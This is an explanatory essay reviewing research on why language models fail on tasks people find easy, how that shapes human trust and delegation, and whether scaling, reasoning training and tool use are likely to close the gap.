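Nobody can try a model on every task, so people try a few and guess how it will do on the rest. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan call the rule behind these guesses the human generalisation function. It describes how seeing a model's answer to one question changes a person's belief that it will get another right. For example, someone might give a model a 60% chance of correctly answering a question about metabolism, then lower that to 40% after seeing it fail a chemistry question.

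To measure this function, the researchers recruited people online and gave each person 15 pairs of questions. For each pair, participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered the other, and could then revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

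For most randomly chosen pairs, people didn't change their estimates, so the researchers began to favour pairs that were more likely to change them. BERT, a small language model trained on the survey, could usually predict which pairs would do so. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, it would pick the right one about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the model's answer was right. BERT also predicted that a wrong answer would change people's estimates more often than a right one (46% of the time against 32%).

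In a smaller test with chemistry and logic questions, participants knew that each answer came from either a person or an AI system, but not which. Their confidence predicted what the person would get right next better than it predicted what the AI would. This suggests that people generalise in ways that work reasonably well for other people and less well for language models.

### How a better model can do worse

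A model that is better than another at some questions and worse at none can still give its users worse results if its successes lead them to trust it on questions it can't answer. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two models. The weaker one can do only arithmetic. The stronger one can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people learn first.

Suppose a user has 100 questions of each type. With the weaker model, the user correctly concludes that it can only do arithmetic. With the stronger one, the user sees it succeed at multivariable calculus and trusts it with everything. A right answer is worth one point, and the cost of a wrong one depends on the work:

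| | Weaker model | Stronger model, trusted with everything | Stronger model, user knows its weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions given to the model | 100 | 300 | 200 |
| Right | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Total if a wrong answer costs half a point | 100 | 150 | 200 |
| Total if a wrong answer costs three points | 100 | −100 | 200 |

A user who trusts the stronger model too much is still better off using it when mistakes have minor consequences, but would be better off with the weaker model when the consequences are serious.

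The example proves that such a reversal is possible, but the evidence that it happens with real models is weak. Vafa and colleagues compared eight models by how well people's expectations would match their results. Their score rewards confidence in questions the model gets right and doubt about those it gets wrong. The weight on wrong answers depends on how sure a user has to be before relying on the model. For a user who has to be 99% sure, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one. These are the scores for four of the models, where higher is better:

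| How sure the user has to be | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo | Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | Alpaca (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.528 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.382 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at the 50% and 90% thresholds, and the worst only at 99%. The score at 99% is almost exactly the average doubt about questions the model got wrong. This means people would give GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right on the questions it failed, compared with about 61% for Alpaca, a much weaker model. That small difference may be chance, since the comparison used 500 sampled pairs of questions. The beliefs also came from BERT's predictions of what people would think, not from people who had used these models.

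Some increase in misplaced confidence is almost inevitable, because a stronger model gives more right answers and each one can raise people's confidence in the next. At 99%, the score also hardly depends on how many questions a model got wrong, so GPT-4 could rank last while giving its users the fewest wrong answers. The data suggest that people would be no better at doubting GPT-4's mistakes than a weaker model's, but they don't show that users would have been better off with the weaker model.

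### Expecting a model to struggle where people do

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested one explanation for these misjudgements, which they call human projection. In this account, people judge a model as they would a student, assuming that it has a single level of ability and is more likely to fail questions that people find harder. They therefore take failure on an easy question as a sign of low ability and success on a hard one as a sign of high ability.

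One study tested ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, on 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school test. It measured human difficulty by how many adults got each problem wrong. ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems. Its success rate was almost unrelated to human difficulty, and it missed roughly a fifth of the problems at every level.

A group of 911 people then estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving individual problems. They expected it to succeed about 90% of the time on the easiest problems, which was about 8 points too high, and 65% of the time on the hardest, which was about 17 points too low. Another 222 people made the same estimates about a randomly chosen person. As problems got harder, their estimates fell about twice as steeply as the estimates for ChatGPT, so people didn't treat ChatGPT exactly like a person. Part of the difference seems to come from a belief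 that machines are better at mathematics in general.

The participants also drew stronger conclusions from failures on easy problems and successes on hard ones. After seeing ChatGPT fail an easy problem, they lowered their estimate for a different problem by about 5 percentage points more than after seeing it fail a hard one. After seeing it solve a hard problem, they raised their estimate by about 13 points more than after seeing it solve an easy one. Both figures come from the fitted effect of difficulty. Neither reaction was justified here, because a problem's difficulty for people was such a poor predictor of ChatGPT's performance.

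The same assumption could be reasonable for a different model or subject, because people and models often agree at least weakly about which questions are hard. In *SciPredict* (2026), which asks models to predict the results of scientific experiments, models were more accurate on the experiments that human experts had rated as easier to predict, but the models' own confidence did not distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. The experts were rating the experiments, not forecasting how models would perform, but a user could still have anticipated the models' errors better from those ratings than from the models' confidence.

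### Trust after an easy mistake

An odd mistake can drive people away from a useful tool. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and parenting. Most of its answers are good, but it sometimes misunderstands a question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, neither advice on where to install the seat nor advice on baby food helps, but a person would be much less likely to respond with advice on baby food.

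The researchers collected pairs of real answers that parents had rated as equally useless, although one misunderstanding was more reasonable than the other. They showed 451 parents or expectant parents the reasonable mistakes and 454 the unreasonable ones. Trust fell in both groups, but the drop was 75% larger after the unreasonable mistakes. Participants could then choose a link to the chatbot or to articles on parenting. After reasonable mistakes, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% after unreasonable ones. Only about 15 people (3.3%) in the first group and 6 (1.3%) in the second went on to use it, so the evidence for an effect on actual use is weak.

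*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) found a similar but smaller penalty in a very different system, an AI that had to highlight everyone near a railway track. People's ratings of the AI fell by about 30 points when it missed someone who was barely visible, and by about 12 more when the person was easy to see. Most of the drop was for missing a person at all, which seems sensible when a miss could lead to a death.

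Because of the expectation gap, people can misjudge which tasks to give a model. If they overreact to its mistakes on easy tasks, they can become too cautious and miss out on help it could have given. Impressive successes can make them too trusting, so they give it tasks it gets wrong.

### When consultants followed the model's advice

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) shows the second problem in professional work. This field experiment, which gave "jagged" its current meaning, studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The peer-reviewed version is recent, but the consultants used GPT-4 as it was in April 2023.

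About half of the consultants worked on 18 tasks for launching a new shoe, such as proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. The others had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. Senior staff at the firm helped design both assignments to be realistic and about equally complex. In each group, some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it well.

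On the shoe tasks, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the work and were 25.1% faster. Graders, who didn't know which consultants had used GPT-4, rated the GPT-4 users' answers about 32% higher.

In the brand case, the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything necessary, but notes from interviews with company staff included details that changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants recommended the right brand. With GPT-4, 70.6% did, and with GPT-4 and the introduction, 60% did. The difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the introduction helped people see that the spreadsheet was not enough.

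GPT-4 also made the wrong recommendations harder to spot. Graders who had not been told the right answer rated the recommendations of consultants with GPT-4 as clearer and more persuasive, even when they were wrong. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, attributes the wrong recommendations to over-reliance, because consultants tended to trust GPT-4's analysis and follow it to the wrong conclusion. People also accepted plausible wrong answers in the 2024 study by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues.

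These results don't show how often professionals face tasks like this one. The researchers tested only one such task, and they revised it until GPT-4 would fail without substantial help. The consultants also never predicted where GPT-4 would fail, so the experiment shows the harm misplaced trust can do but doesn't measure the gap between expected and actual failures. Newer models might well notice the details in the interview notes and solve this case, but their users could still trust wrong answers on other tasks.

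### What nearby successes reveal

The economist Joshua Gans offers a theory of how reliable a model is between the tasks it is known to do well. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, he imagines tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The model knows the right answers at random points on the line and estimates the answers in between. If the nearest known points are a distance *a* away on one side and *b* on the other, the expected squared error is:

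error = ab / (a + b)

The error halfway between two known points is 0.5 if they are 2 units apart and 2 if they are 8 units apart. Successes on both sides of a task are therefore reassuring only if they are close to it. In the calculus example, the user saw the stronger model succeed at both simpler and more advanced mathematics, but that didn't help the user predict how it would do on tasks in between. Users also can't see where tasks fall on the line, and two questions that mean the same to a parent may be far apart for a chatbot.

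Gans compares the gaps between known points to the spans of a bridge, where long spans are dangerous. If half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. Someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. In the same way, a user with a random task is more likely to land in a large gap than a small one. A benchmark will underestimate this risk if it draws too many questions from areas the model knows well, but not if its questions are a fair sample of what users ask.

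In this theory, scaling adds known points. Doubling their number would shorten the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the longer spans would still make up 80% of the distance the user travels. Gans concludes that scaling makes a model more reliable without making it less jagged, because the longer spans stay just as long relative to the average.

However, his formulas imply that the problem shrinks quickly for a user who can tolerate a fixed amount of error. The table starts with a model whose average error equals that amount. A perfect answer is worth 1, an answer with the most error the user can tolerate is worth 0, and worse answers have negative value.

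| Number of known points | Tasks with too much error | Average value if the user relies on every answer | Average value if the user can see which answers to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 39% | 0 | 0.34 |
| Doubled | 12% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Doubled again | 1% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Each doubling halves the average error but cuts the share of unacceptable answers by much more. Knowing which answers to avoid helps a lot at first but hardly at all by the last row. Average improvement can therefore nearly remove the problem if users keep doing the same work. The problem can persist if they give a better model work where errors matter more. For example, a user whose tolerance for error halved with every doubling would still find 39% of the answers unacceptable.

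This is a theory without data, and some of its assumptions may make scaling look better than it is. It assumes the known points are spread evenly on average, but real training may cover whole subjects thinly. It also assumes that a larger model keeps every point the smaller one had, so it never gets worse at anything. Real replacements can get worse, as GPT-5.6 Luna did on the easiest Dutch word puzzles when run without reasoning.

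### Learning where a model fails

The expectation gap could close if models became more regular, so that ordinary expectations were right more often, or if people learned each model's peculiarities. Training might help make models more regular. In an interview in MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux suggests taking into account what people will infer from a model's mistakes, because some mistakes damage trust more than others.

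People learn some of an AI's strengths and weaknesses from experience, but the experiments suggest that they don't develop a full picture. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

Dreyfuss and Raux gave people a simpler pattern to learn and more time to learn it. Participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a mathematics problem to a person or to an AI, and after each one they saw whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the blue problems, which were easy for them, and 23% of the green problems, which were hard. The AI solved 66% of each colour. The best policy was to give blue problems to people and green ones to the AI. This would solve 72% of problems overall, compared with 66% for giving every problem to the AI.

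At the end, participants chose who would handle each colour from then on. Of 59 people who had worked with a human-like AI, which had a name and appeared to type its answers, 55% chose the best policy and 34% assigned every colour to the AI. Of 58 who had worked with a plain "black box", 73% chose the best policy and 15% assigned every colour to the AI. The less human presentation seems to have helped people notice that the AI's strengths differed from a person's.

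Most people in both groups therefore learned the pattern. This is more encouraging than the researchers' theory, in which someone who projects human difficulty onto an AI always ends up using it for everything or nothing. But participants could see from the colours which problems belonged together, and tasks at work aren't labelled. A regular user gets far more than 60 chances to learn, though these experiments can't show whether months of practice make up for the lack of labels.

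Researchers have tracked how models perform across generations, for instance on famous puzzles that Malek and colleagues made easy. The experiments on people's expectations tracked how people learned within a study, but not over several generations of models. Vafa and colleagues recommend repeating their survey over time, since people may come to understand models better.

Lessons from one model can also be wrong for the next. GPT-4o usually miscounted letters in Malek and colleagues' simplest counting test, so its users had good reason to count for themselves. Users who kept doing so with o1 were checking for a weakness it no longer showed on that test.

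## Why might scaling close the gap, and why might it not?

Scaling and newer training methods address most of the known causes of errors on easy tasks, so the error rate on these tasks will probably keep falling. There is less reason to expect that the remaining errors will be more common on tasks people find harder. Most experiments on the causes used tasks that look simple, but did not measure how many people would get them right.

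### Letters, pictures and familiar puzzles

Language models make spelling mistakes partly because they never receive letters. Software first splits the text into tokens and replaces each token with a number. "Strawberry" may reach the model as two or three numbers, and nothing in them shows that the word has three r's. The model has to learn each token's spelling from its training text. Splitting causes similar trouble with numerals. GPT-4's software split 3913 into 391 and 3, so its digits didn't line up with those of 92.

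A larger model can memorise more spellings, but reasoning training addresses the problem more directly. A reasoning model can write out a word letter by letter, which usually makes each letter its own token, and then count the letters. This is probably a large part of why o1 counted letters so much better than GPT-4o in Malek and colleagues' simplest test. The next generation of models should therefore make few spelling mistakes when reasoning, but may still make them when answering immediately.

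Weak vision has a different cause. A model learns to interpret images largely from pictures with captions. A caption may mention a clock on the wall but seldom gives the time, so more captioned pictures teach the model little about reading clock hands. Once developers know about such a gap, they can fill it by training the model on pictures made for the purpose, such as thousands of drawn clocks labelled with the time.

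A model can also read a picture correctly and then reason its way to a wrong answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,842 cases in which a model could have given the right answer partway through its reasoning but ended with a wrong one. Most of these reversals came from faulty logic or new misreadings of the picture, and only a small fraction came from arithmetic mistakes.

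Models fail on altered versions of famous puzzles because they are trained to predict which text is likely to come next. Thousands of copies of a puzzle in the training data make its usual answer very likely, and one changed word may not be enough to outweigh them. Scaling could help or hurt, since a larger model memorises more but also makes better use of the details in a question. The second effect seems to have been stronger in Malek and colleagues' results, because newer models lost far fewer points on the altered puzzles.

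Reasoning models also invent details, as Heyman and Zylberberg (2025) found in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*. In one version of their test, models get a list of all the friendships among eight people and must decide whether each person can wear one of four shirt colours without matching a friend. Models often wrongly answered no, and many of them had added a friendship that wasn't on the list. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly answered no 16 times, and 15 of those answers would have been right if the invented friendships had existed. Invented details explain some models' errors much better than others'. On the mathematical version of the same problems, they accounted for only 17 of 143 such errors by Grok 3 Mini at low reasoning effort.

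The friendship that models most often invented was between George and Heather, the last two people on the list, although the problems gave no reason to single them out. More reasoning reduced the errors sharply. At high effort, o3-mini gave 2 wrong answers in 2,500 attempts at the shirt problems and Grok 3 Mini gave 5.

Few people could solve the eight-person problems in their heads, but the same study included an easy version with four people and two colours. Most of the models newer than o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 made no mistakes on it in 630 attempts, which suggests an error rate below about 0.5%. Newer models had thus nearly stopped making errors caused by invented details on the easiest problems, but they still made them on harder ones.

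### What training rewards

Reinforcement learning can leave rare mistakes on easy tasks almost entirely uncorrected. In a common form of it, the model attempts each problem several times, and training strengthens whatever set the better attempts apart from the worse ones. If every attempt succeeds, there is nothing to compare, and the model learns nothing from that problem. With eight attempts per problem, a model that fails 1% of the time will succeed on every attempt for 92% of problems. If it fails half the time, more than 99% of problems will produce both successes and failures. Developers who want the most improvement for their money will therefore choose problems that the model often fails.

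Training by trial and error needs a way to score each attempt, which is easy for a sum or a program and difficult for a tactful email. Developers stop reporting a benchmark once every model scores 95% on it, as happened with GSM8K, so they have less reason to fix the remaining errors. Most benchmarks also reward guessing over admitting doubt.

Developers may still be able to train away errors on easy tasks. Letter-counting questions and short sums are even simpler to score than olympiad problems, so developers could generate millions of them and train on only the ones the model gets wrong. Errors are harder to remove on easy tasks that have no answer key, such as working out what a user meant by a vague request.

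### When ordinary models beat reasoning models

Reasoning helps with spelling and invented details, but it might cause other errors on easy tasks. The best-known evidence comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), in which Apple researchers used four puzzles that become harder as pieces are added. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In another, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom.

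The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on and off, and compared DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. On the simplest puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Both kinds of model failed completely on the largest puzzles.

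On simple puzzles, Claude often found the solution early in its reasoning and then went on to explore wrong ones, which may be why the extra work didn't help. With one to four disks, the solutions it considered tended to become less accurate as it continued, while with five to seven they improved slightly.

*The Illusion of Thinking* states in its abstract that ordinary models outperform reasoning models on simple puzzles, but its results section describes their performance as comparable or better. The difference may be small. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) point out in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* that the original paper gives no confidence intervals. A model that succeeds 95% of the time has a 28% chance of getting all 25 attempts right, so a test of this size can barely distinguish it from a perfect one. One comparison also gave both kinds of model the same total number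 of tokens and counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded, which favours ordinary models because their attempts are shorter and they can make more of them.

Most of the public argument was about the largest puzzles. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so the study had marked models as failing for not solving an impossible puzzle. He also argued that models cut long answers short to save space. When he asked for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one. But he ran too few trials for firm conclusions, and the program is a textbook exercise that a model could recall without being able to carry out the moves.

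Output limits can't explain the models' failures on the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi. The solution takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's own estimate, and the models could write 64,000. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the test with a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no answer was cut off.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) let Gemini 2.5 Pro work through the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, but it still struggled at around eight disks. On solvable river-crossing puzzles, it reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four. It did worst with only four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where there are few ways to succeed. The number of pieces in a puzzle was therefore a poor measure of its difficulty for the model.

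These replies weaken the claim that reasoning models hit a fundamental limit, but none of them retested the simplest puzzles with and without reasoning, which is the comparison that matters most for easy tasks.

### Does longer reasoning spoil easy answers?

Overthinking is reasoning that continues after it has stopped being useful. *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026) gives the example of a model asked for 1 raised to an enormous power. The answer is 1, but the model starts by writing out what a power is and noting that this one must be huge. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models can write tens or even hundreds of times more than ordinary models on trivial problems, for a marginal gain in accuracy.

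This wastes time and money, but it causes errors on easy tasks only if the extra reasoning turns right answers into wrong ones. Guan, Li and colleagues measured this in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) by interrupting six open models at many points in their reasoning and having them answer 16 times from each point. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning came after accuracy first reached its peak, and accuracy at the end was 9 points below that peak.

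Within a model family, larger versions lost less accuracy, although they wasted about the same share of their reasoning:

| Model | Parameters | Reasoning after the peak | Accuracy lost since the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 7 billion | 66.7% | 13.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 14 billion | 64.8% | 9.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 32 billion | 68.6% | 8.9 points |
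| Qwen3 Thinking | 4 billion | 70.5% | 9.1 points |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 30 billion | 74.4% | 5.6 points |

Chance explains some of the loss. If a model's true success rate were 50% at every point and each estimate were based on 16 answers, the highest of 20 estimates would be about 23 points above the last one by luck alone. This effect is much smaller when a model is nearly always right, so chance may also explain part of larger models' advantage.

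On easier questions, more of the reasoning was wasted, but the extra reasoning did less harm to accuracy. On MATH500, a set of competition problems that strong models mostly solve, 78.8% of the reasoning came after accuracy peaked, but accuracy fell by only 1.8 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by 17 points.

Caldarella and colleagues found the same pattern with pictures. Stopping each model as soon as it reached the right answer would have raised accuracy by about 10 points on average, with the largest gains on harder tests. Nobody could do this without already knowing the answer, and the method also credits models for lucky guesses they later drop. Luck probably isn't the whole explanation, because models dropped right answers more often on open questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where guessing is easier.

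Comparing reasoning with no reasoning at all is a fairer test of whether it harms easy answers. On AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, all five models in Caldarella and colleagues' main results scored 0.4 to 1.2 points higher overall with reasoning. One of them, R1-VL, rose from 79.6% to 80.3%, while on the harder MathVerse it rose from 26.2% to 52.8%. Similarly, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that more reasoning made no significant difference on simpler tests of understanding other people's beliefs and did harm only on complex ones.

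Irrelevant information is the clearest danger on easy questions. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) asked models how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has, and added distracting text to the question. Models made mistakes when the distractions resembled part of the problem, such as mathematics or program code. Remarks about psychology did no harm, however long the models reasoned. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) sorted each model's answers to the same question by length and found that longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark when the question included misleading material. This doesn't prove that length caused the errors, because a model may also write more when it is already confused.

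Training can reduce overthinking. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes an experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 used about 300 more tokens to square a number than to add numbers and then square the result. The headline overstates the study, since most of the ten models tested reasoned longer on harder tasks. When the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to match its effort to the task, its accuracy rose by 5 points on average.

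However, *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) compared several methods for cutting overthinking and found that they often made models reason too little on problems that needed it. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) recommends sending simple questions to models that don't reason. But "how many r's are in strawberry" looks simple, and it is the kind of question that models get wrong when they answer immediately. A system that reasons less on questions that seem easy could bring back errors that reasoning had removed.

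### Do the remaining errors become more random?

Users can learn to avoid errors that recur every time, while asking again can expose errors that vary. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied which kind of error is more common as models grow. They asked models the same questions at least 30 times and split the total error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the model's tendency towards a particular wrong answer, and variance is the inconsistency between attempts. The researchers define "incoherence" as the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model's errors are always the same and 1 if they are entirely inconsistent.

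Incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise even as models improve. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a larger model has 0.05 of each. The larger model has a quarter of the total error and is more consistent, but its incoherence is 50%, up from 25%.

Hägele and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on the MMLU knowledge questions. Larger models did better on questions of every difficulty and improved fastest on the hardest. As models grew, their remaining errors became more systematic on easy questions and tended to become more random on the hardest ones, though the researchers describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy.

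Across several tests, errors were also more random when models reasoned for longer. This held even when the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Errors in the longer half were clearly more random, although accuracy was similar. The LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests another explanation, that a long argument can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can. In that case, the pattern would come from the questions and would be little evidence about the models.

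In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the everyday meaning of the word. Another critique, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies. Both objections apply more to the paper's conclusions about dangerous AI behaviour than to its simpler finding about repeated questions.

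For easy tasks, a bigger limitation is how the study defined "easy". It grouped questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, so a question that any person could answer would count as hard if the model reasoned about it for a long time. With that caveat, the results suggest that the next generation of models will make fewer errors on questions they answer quickly, but that those errors will be more repeatable, so asking again would catch few of them. On harder questions, combining several answers should help more. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers to GPQA questions, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same.

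### The case for closure

Sutskever guessed in 2022 that the discrepancy might diminish, which could happen if models get better at everything at once. The Qwen3 results are good evidence for this, since those models differ mainly in size and the larger ones did better at every level of difficulty. If the trend continues, the next generation will fail less often on any fixed set of easy tasks. The best counterargument is that models can improve at every level without their success rate falling steadily as tasks get harder. The larger Qwen3 models improved faster on the hardest questions, which flattens the curve of success against difficulty.

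Progress on longer tasks is another reason to think scaling might close the gap. An agent that completes a day's work has to get many small steps right, because uncorrected mistakes compound. If agents fail at a constant rate throughout a task, as Toby Ord suggests, each doubling of their time horizon should roughly halve their errors on very short tasks. Errors would fall by less if agents are mainly getting better at correcting their mistakes.

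Khan and colleagues at the drug company Pfizer put more weight on tools and checking. They let two OpenAI models run programs to solve a river-crossing puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat that holds four. GPT-4o wrote a program based on a flawed plan and presented the invalid result. o4-mini also began with a flawed plan, but it ran a simulation, detected the failure and switched to a plan that worked. Without tools, o4-mini had answered that some solvable puzzles with far fewer pairs were impossible.

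These are single cases, but they show that checking can remove errors that better recall would not. A model with tools can count letters or add numbers with a one-line program and be right essentially every time. But it must first decide to write the program, and it may not, because current evidence shows that many agents can hardly tell their successes from their failures. If Khan and colleagues are right, errors on easy tasks will soon be rare in agents that check their work and will last longest in quick replies.

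Developers also have a commercial reason to fix errors on easy tasks. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, strange mistakes reduced people's trust in a chatbot more than understandable ones did, so a company that wants to keep its customers should fix the strange ones first. But customers complain only about errors they notice, and people often accept wrong answers on subjects they don't know well. Commercial pressure should therefore remove the famous failures from the next generation of models but leave many wrong answers that sound plausible.

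### The case against

The recent speed-up in AI progress may not extend to every kind of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, which rely heavily on mathematics and programming. Epoch AI notes that these fields suit reinforcement learning because computers can check answers automatically. The data best fit a separate trend for reasoning models, which jumped ahead and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

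The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It is a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which models have five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Since these problems also involve programming and are scored automatically, the result doesn't show that models are improving more slowly at tasks without answer keys. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained models for such restricted conditions, and adds that there is only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change. If the broader worry is right, the next generation will improve quickly at sums and code and more slowly at easy tasks that depend on judgement, such as noticing that an instruction was a joke.

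A related argument is that there are too many unusual situations to prepare a model for. In line with this, ARC Prize claimed that the leading models of 2025 could reason only in areas their training had covered. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are a million kinds of trap, and the second most common turns up half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Correcting the 1,000 most common kinds would leave 48% of failures, correcting 10,000 would leave 32%, and correcting 100,000 would still leave 16%.

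This calculation assumes that each correction fixes only one kind of trap. If one improvement fixes thousands of related kinds, as learning to spell words out seems to have done for letter counting, the remaining failures could disappear much faster. Newly written questions can help test which view is right. If developers are mostly fixing one kind of trap at a time, the next generation will do well on published traps but little better than its predecessor on new traps of unfamiliar kinds.

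Even steady progress could take a long time to make models dependable. Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's work on self-driving, calls this the "march of nines". Getting from 99% to 99.9% reliability takes about as much work as getting from 90% to 99%. A system that looks impressive in a demonstration may therefore still be several steps away from being safe to leave alone. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar assumption about agents.

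The argument is about cost, and developers have been increasing their spending quickly. On Ord's model, METR's January estimates imply that the failure rate per minute fell about fivefold in the nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. If that pace holds, the rate would fall tenfold in roughly a year, so each yearly generation would add one nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%. Someone who needs 99.99% reliability from a model that achieves 99% would have to wait about two years, and longer if the remaining errors on easy tasks are the kind that training rarely covers.

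Another objection would hold even if errors became very rare. Shojaee and colleagues argue that the difficulty of a problem for a model depends on what it has seen in training as well as on the problem itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11. They suspect that examples of the river puzzle are scarcer on the web. Lawsen argues instead that each move in the Tower of Hanoi is trivial to choose, while other puzzles require a search. Gemini 2.5 Pro later had little trouble with the kind of river puzzle that Claude had failed, in which the boat holds two, so a particular failure can disappear with a different model.

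A new model could still have its own odd failures, because it will keep learning from text and automatic rewards, while people learn from years of seeing, handling and talking about things. On this view, the next generation won't agree much more with people about which tasks are harder, even if it makes fewer errors on easy ones. If a model failed only one easy task in 10,000, most users would have no reason to care about this disagreement. It would matter to someone who gives a model millions of easy tasks, because the model would still fail 100 per million, and knowing which tasks people find hard would give little help in finding those failures.
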